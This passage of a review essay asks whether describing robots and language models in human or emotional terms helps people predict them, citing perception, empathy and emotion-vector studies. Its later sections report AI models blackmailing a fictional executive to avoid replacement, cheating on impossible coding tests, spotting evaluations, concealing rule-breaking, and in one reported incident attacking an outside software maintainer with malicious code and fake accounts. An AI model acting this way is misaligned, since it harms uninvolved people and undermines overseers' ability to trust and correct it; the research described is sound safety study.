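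Someone who had worked out that the robot couldn't see through clear plastic would have the same score so far as someone who had merely learned that it picks the wrong basket. A further trial without any curtain would help to separate these possibilities, because the first person would expect the robot to point correctly and the second would expect another mistake.

In another experiment, 65 people watched three trials, with an opaque curtain, a transparent curtain and noisy containers. About half of them first read what the robot could or couldn't perceive. This group got 63 per cent of its predictions right, compared with 44 per cent for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). The information made a significant difference only when people read that the robot could see through opaque materials.

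Thellman and Ziemke conclude from this that telling people about a robot's senses might not help much. But the experiment included only 74 predictions, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, and an increase of 19 percentage points would be useful in practice. The result is too uncertain to conflict with the finding that couples did better when they asked.

Nobody in these experiments was told to imagine being the robot, so the results don't show whether such instructions would help. They do suggest that people who tried would start from what they themselves would see. A viewer who imagined being behind the opaque curtain would picture black cloth, and would probably become more confident in the wrong answer.

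### Ratings of a robot's mind

Many more studies measure how people rate a robot's mind than how accurately they predict its behaviour. In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 studies and found that people attribute mental states more to robots than to computers, and more to humans than to robots. This tendency also depends on the person's age and motivation and on the robot's appearance and behaviour. The review's main findings don't settle whether attributing mental states to robots makes people's predictions more accurate.

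The review also found conflicts between what people say about robots' minds and what their behaviour or brain activity suggests. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from an online study of 155 people. Participants watched a humanoid robot keep track of a ball under one of two cups while a person deliberately distracted it and moved the ball twice. Nineteen per cent predicted that the robot would still find the ball, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that these people credited it with understanding the person's intentions.

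Participants then played a game with a virtual version of the robot. Their earlier predictions were related to how they played, but not to how they rated the robot's ability to reason about intentions. Seeing the robot find the ball changed their ratings but not their play. A questionnaire about a robot's mind may therefore be a poor guide to what someone expects the robot to do, and a change in the ratings doesn't show that their predictions have changed, let alone improved.

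### Feeling able to predict a machine

People may be especially likely to attribute a mind to a machine when they can't predict it. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) propose that people humanise things partly out of "effectance motivation", the basic desire to master one's environment. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later book chapter, says this includes wanting to control, predict and understand what happens around us. In five studies, Waytz and colleagues increased this motivation, for example by making something non-human seem less predictable, and found that people humanised it more.

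In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Nicholas Epley, who worked on both this research and the perspective-taking experiments, gives the example of a car. The driver thinks nothing of it when it starts, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it."

If humanising a machine satisfies the desire to understand it, the machine should feel more predictable afterwards, but the person's predictions may be no more accurate. Suppose an office printer jams at random on one day in five, and a clerk decides that it plays up when people are in a hurry. Every jam on a busy day seems to confirm her explanation, but if she predicts a jam whenever she is in a hurry, she will be wrong four times out of five. A colleague who thinks of the printer as a badly made machine and never predicts a jam will be right four times out of five, although he may feel that he doesn't understand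 it at all.

Even people who know each other well can greatly overestimate how accurately they predict each other. In Eyal and colleagues' final experiment, members of couples thought on average that they had got 13.7 answers exactly right, but they had got 6.2. Those who had imagined their partner's day expected about one more right answer than the control group did and got about one fewer. This difference may be chance, because the strategies did not differ significantly in how overconfident they made people. People who had asked their partner about every statement did far better than the others but were hardly more confident, so they apparently couldn't tell that their method was working.

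Perspective-taking made people less confident in their judgements of strangers in pictures and videos, and had no reliable effect on their confidence about people they had met. So it doesn't always give people an illusion of understanding. Whichever method people use, their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

This research also shows why it would be hard to learn from everyday life whether humanising a machine helps people predict it. If people attribute minds mainly to machines that baffle them, those who do so most will often predict worst, even if attributing a mind helps a little. The experiment with the dish-clearing robot points to the opposite problem. People offered a bonus for predicting the robot's actions attributed more human qualities to it, so those who humanise most might also be the most motivated and attentive, and they would predict well because they were paying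 attention. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to humanise the machine or not, then scoring everyone's predictions.

### Feeling for a robot without having to predict it

In *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?*, Gena, Manini and colleagues (2023) tried to induce empathy by adapting the Sudoku experiment in which the robot Nao says it fears losing its memory. Thirty-two master's students in computing subjects did a crossword with Nao's help. For half of them, chosen at random, Nao began to malfunction after five minutes, said it was afraid and begged them not to tell the programmer.

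Afterwards, the students rated Nao's capacity for emotions such as fear and happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had seen the malfunction gave it 5.75 on average, and the others gave it 2.87. Seventy-five per cent of those who had seen the malfunction said that Nao seemed able to feel emotions, compared with 37.5 per cent of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its thinking, desires, imagination or senses.

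Gena and colleagues suggest that empathy is connected to attributing mental states. The experiment can't show that empathy caused the higher ratings, because a robot that says it is afraid gives people a direct reason to tick "fear", even if they feel no empathy for it. Of the sixteen students who saw the malfunction, only eleven gave usable answers about their own feelings, and five of those mentioned fear.

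Even if empathy caused the higher ratings, they would be of limited use for prediction. Knowing what Nao can detect and what it is trying to do would help predict its next move, but the students who saw it in distress did not rate it significantly higher on either. One of them cared enough to hope that Nao would stay upright but couldn't tell how it would react.

Nao's program started a timer when the student said hello and began the malfunction when the time was up, so Nao's fear had nothing to do with the conversation or the crossword. A student who knew about the timer could have predicted the outburst to the minute without feeling anything, while one who shared Nao's fear might reasonably have expected reassurance to calm the robot.

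The comparison group happened to experience a real fault when a weak internet connection delayed Nao's replies. Six of the sixteen students reported that something had gone wrong. One complained that Nao "did not listen to what I was saying", and added that the connection was probably to blame. The complaint describes how the delay felt, but the guess about the connection is more useful for prediction, because it implies that Nao will stay slow however clearly anyone speaks and will reply faster where the signal is better.

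Gena and colleagues did not ask the students to predict anything, so their experiment does not show whether those who felt for Nao would have predicted its behaviour better or worse. Thellman and Ziemke scored predictions but did nothing to make viewers care about the robot. A study could easily combine the two designs. All participants would read the same description of what a robot detects and how it responds, and half would also hear it plead for its memory. Everyone would then predict what it does in new situations, some where a frightened person would behave as the robot does and some where a frightened person would behave differently. If empathy improves prediction in general, those who heard the plea should predict better in both kinds of situation. If it only makes them expect human behaviour, they should predict better in the first kind and worse in the second.

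## Does describing language models in emotional terms help predict them?

Observers who expect a robot to react like a person are often wrong, because engineers don't copy people when they write software such as a route planner. Emotional descriptions are more likely to help predict language models, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found patterns that correspond to emotions such as fear and desperation, and showed that strengthening or weakening these patterns changes the model's behaviour.

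### A character learned from human writing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue human text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Representing emotions helps too, because a frustrated customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one.

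In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to write as a single character, a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should react to everything, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. On this account, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the model could already write.

This would explain some odd behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to teach. When someone asks Claude why humans crave sugar, it writes about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

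The account also helps explain why a model began to express a wish to harm people after researchers trained it to slip security flaws into code. When they used the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for the flaws, it didn't. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes flawed code on request may only be following instructions. An observer who asked what kind of person would write these replies could have predicted both results. However, Marks and colleagues are explaining results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for.

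### What software can lose

A language model is a large file of numbers, with no mechanical parts to break, and switching it off is reversible as long as somebody keeps a copy. It can still lose function. Its owner can shut it down or replace it with a newer model, and further training can remove abilities it had. It can also run out of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) in the middle of a job, because the number it can use is limited.

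The delivery robot could be fragile without avoiding damage. A language model may instead act to prevent a shutdown that would do it little lasting harm, because people and machines in human writing often fear being destroyed. An onlooker who imagines being switched off and feels dread has misunderstood what shutdown does to the model's file, but she might still predict the model's behaviour correctly, since it learned from the writing of people who would have felt the same dread.

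Sofroniew and colleagues describe a milder case. Deep into a programming session, Claude wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The pattern for "desperate" then became more active and the one for "happy" less so. But Claude only planned to work efficiently, as a well-designed program without emotions would too.

### Finding the vectors

The researchers began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that way, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which at any point in a text is a long list of numbers. They calculated a vector, a list of the same length, for each emotion:

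emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being stories. The researchers also removed the main ways the model's activity varied across emotionally neutral texts. They could then measure how strongly any new text activated the vector for, say, "afraid".

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says they took Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises from safe to life-threatening, although only the number in the message changes.

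To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which means strengthening or weakening a vector while the model works by adding a multiple of it to the model's activity, or subtracting one. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added amount is one-twentieth of the typical size of the activity at that stage of processing.

The researchers first tried this on the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the activities in every possible pair, in both orders. From its 4,032 choices, they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being "trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those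 that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

The researchers then steered the model as it read half of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, an activity that the model had chosen over another half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those most closely correlated with the model's preferences also changed them most when strengthened (r = 0.85). But the model was choosing between descriptions of activities and answering in a single word, so the results may not show what it would do with a real task.

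### Blackmail and impossible code

The researchers also ran a more lifelike test, in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Alex can ignore this or use the affair to blackmail him. The researchers used an early, pre-release snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the released model recognises the scenario as a test so often that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

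Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed Kyle 22 per cent of the time in one version of the scenario. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, gives 22 per cent as the rate across a set of similar scenarios. In one example of blackmail, the "desperate" vector was highly active as the model reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided to act. Across six versions of the scenario, those that led to more blackmail also tended to show higher activation of the vector before the model had written anything.

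Another set of tests used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in method. The numbers in every test list happened to be evenly spaced, like 1, 2, 3, so the model could pass by using a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt and less active once the trick had worked.

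Steering had large effects on both tests. These are the rates at a strength of 0.05:

| Steering | Blackmailed Kyle | Cheated on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector to about 70 per cent when they strongly amplified it. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's behaviour and don't merely accompany it. Sofroniew and colleagues add that many other processes probably contribute to blackmail and cheating, and that some of these are not at all human-like.

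They say that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people feeling an emotion and are produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything. Their results don't depend on whether it does, which fits the argument that predicting a machine doesn't require it to have experiences.

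### The case for thinking of the model as a person

Anthropic uses these results to argue against the taboo on anthropomorphising AI. It agrees that attributing emotions to models can lead people to trust them too much or become too attached, but says that "anthropomorphic reasoning is essential" for understanding their behaviour. Calling a model "desperate" describes a specific, measurable pattern that affects the model's behaviour. People who refuse to think in such terms may miss important behaviour.

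The experiments support the weaker claim that patterns researchers found using emotion words have roughly the effects those words suggest. Anthropic suggests monitoring these patterns so that a surge in "desperate" or "panicked" triggers closer checks on what a model is doing. This alarm would work equally well if engineers numbered the patterns instead of naming them after emotions. The words are more useful beforehand, for suggesting which situations might activate a pattern and what might follow. Someone who had never thought of a model as desperate might not have looked for a link between failed tests and blackmail.

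Most chatbot users can't see the vectors, however, and have to judge from the conversation. Several of the study's findings suggest that this would be difficult.

When the researchers strengthened "desperate", the model cheated more, but its writing could remain calm and methodical. When they weakened "calm" by the same amount, it cheated just as much on the adding task, but its writing included capitalised outbursts and the question of whether it was "supposed to CHEAT". A reader who relied on emotional language would have caught the second kind of cheating and missed the first. Reasoning from the situation would have worked better, because many people who have failed several times at an impossible task consider cutting corners, whether or not they sound upset.

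Strengthening anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which blackmail fell. At 0.1, the model stopped scheming and told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over Kyle. Predicting that angrier models always blackmail more would therefore fail, although people in a rage also ruin their own plans. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail, which also seems human, since nerves hold people back. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail.

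Each of these results sounds natural once we know it, but the opposite result might have too. If strengthening "sad" had increased blackmail, we could have said that miserable people have nothing to lose. Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay where it is, raised the same problem. An emotional explanation that fits either result doesn't help anyone predict which will happen, so the fair test is whether people can say in advance what each emotion will do.

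In Sonnet 4.5, the vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than a lasting mood like the sadness a person keeps feeling after terrible news. The emotion need not be the assistant's own. The "desperate" vector was already active while the model was reading Kyle's email begging a colleague to keep his secret. If a user asks for a story about a bankrupt baker, the same vector may be highly active without helping to predict how the model will handle the user's next request.

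The researchers looked for a more permanent record of mood by training a detector on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The detector identified the right emotion in 76 per cent of the dialogues with hidden feelings, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers therefore doubted that it had found a real mood, though they acknowledge that their methods may have missed one.

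A model can still seem to have a steady mood, because each time it writes, it can refer back to the earlier conversation and activate a similar pattern. The difference from a person's mood matters once the conversation ends. A programmer who has failed at ten tasks may be short-tempered at the eleventh, but a model that starts the eleventh in a new session, with no record of the others, has no earlier text to reactivate the pattern of desperation.

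### Is "desperate" the right word?

Some critics accept the measurements but not the labels. *The Anthropic Problem*, an essay by a psychologist, objects that because the researchers started with 171 human emotion words, their method could only describe the model's states in terms of the nearest human emotions. The essay proposes that the "desperate" vector is really an avoidance of failure, learned because post-training punishes failure, and compares this to a trauma response.

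The objection to the method is fair, but this alternative doesn't fit the evidence well. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors behaved broadly the same before and after post-training, so the model seems to have learned them mostly from human writing. In the blackmail test, the model hadn't failed at anything and was only about to be replaced. The alternative also borrows its term, "trauma response", from human psychology.

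*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a more promising alternative, that the model represents situations rather than emotions. The "desperate" vector might represent something like "an agent under pressure that is running out of options". Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector made from stories about desperate people would also capture the situations. The model would then cheat because characters in such situations often cheat in human writing.

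Peiris cites the calm cheating among the evidence, arguing that a truly desperate model should sound desperate. This argument isn't very strong, since desperate people often hide their desperation. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, supports a better one. In one set of tests, strengthening positive emotions made the model take destructive actions more often, while strengthening negative emotions made it stop and think. Strengthening the personality trait "perfectionist" also made it more careful. Peiris suggests that "paranoid" and "perfectionist" have the same effect because both put the model in a situation that calls for caution.

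The destructive actions did not fit the prediction that bad moods make a model dangerous in general, which someone might have made if they knew only that desperation leads to cheating. A defender of emotional labels can reply that fear and desperation affect people differently too. Peiris answers that the theory becomes hard to test if every new result can be attributed to a different emotion.

Peiris therefore proposes measuring the emotion vectors during two episodes in which Mythos Preview broke a rule or cheated and then covered its tracks. Anthropic studied these episodes with other tools, which showed activity related to concealment and avoiding suspicion, but did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If the vectors showed little activity, an alarm that relied on them would miss some of the behaviour that matters most.

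Someone who can see only the conversation would often make the same prediction from either theory. Whether the model represents desperation or a shortage of options, she should expect trouble when it faces a deadline and has no honest way to succeed. Peiris's version is easier to apply because she can check the text for a deadline but would have to guess at a feeling.

The emotion researchers Amit Goldenberg and James Gross raise a different objection in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026). They argue that an emotion has to interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how the whole system deals with it, but doesn't have to involve a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude partly meets the first requirement, but they see no such reorganisation.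 They conclude that the vectors represent the *concepts* of emotions, as a dictionary entry for fear does, without functioning as emotions.

A language model carries out the same fixed sequence of calculations for every word, but its internal activity affects which earlier words most influence the next one, and steering changes that activity. So Goldenberg and Gross go too far when they argue, as part of their case, that the fixed sequence prevents a model's attention from narrowing. Researchers could measure whether steering a model toward "afraid" makes it concentrate on threats. Goldenberg and Gross say that lasting changes of this kind, in several parts of the system, would persuade them.

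Their distinction helps with prediction however we define emotion. If we know a colleague is frightened, we can expect her to be jumpy, overlook things and remember the incident. The experiments with Sonnet 4.5 support only some of the corresponding inferences about a "desperate" model. It is more likely to cheat, but it may not sound upset, and it may show no sign of desperation in its next conversation.

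Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the broader case against describing AI in human terms and list 21 risks. They use the term *linguistic pareidolia* for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. This may happen even when readers know that the text comes from a computer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues want descriptions of models to be based on how the systems are organised and what they can demonstrably do, though they don't claim that every psychological description is wrong. A user's impression that a chatbot sounds hurt doesn't meet this standard, but the emotion vectors partly do, because the researchers found them inside the model and tested their effects.

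### What nobody asked the observers

Sofroniew and colleagues measured a model's internal states and behaviour but did not ask people to predict that behaviour, so their study can't show whether people who empathise with a model predict it better than people who don't.

The blackmail test suggests one way empathy could make predictions worse. A reader who imagines being Alex, with seven minutes left and an obvious way out, may find blackmail very tempting and predict it. But without steering, the model left Kyle alone 78 per cent of the time, so she would be less accurate than a reader who felt nothing and always predicted no blackmail. Empathy might still help her predict which version of the scenario leads to more blackmail, because she would only have to judge where the pressure is greatest.

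She would also need to know whether the model treats the scenario as real, which she couldn't infer from Alex's predicament. Given the same affair and deadline, the released version of Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone, because it so often treats the scenario as a likely test.

### What a model says and what it does

It is risky to instead ask a model what it thinks of an act and assume that it will behave accordingly, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to an uninvolved software maintainer and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went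 beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and the company's usual safeguards against hacking off.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. The model frequently attacked outsiders even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper also used 100 scenarios to measure how often models would attack people or organisations unconnected with their task.

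Asking worked well for the couples who questioned each other about their opinions, but they were predicting answers to a questionnaire, not behaviour. People's conduct also often falls short of their stated principles. During the task, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. It could therefore condemn an attack on real people when asked and still carry one out, because it had concluded for invalid reasons that nobody real was involved.
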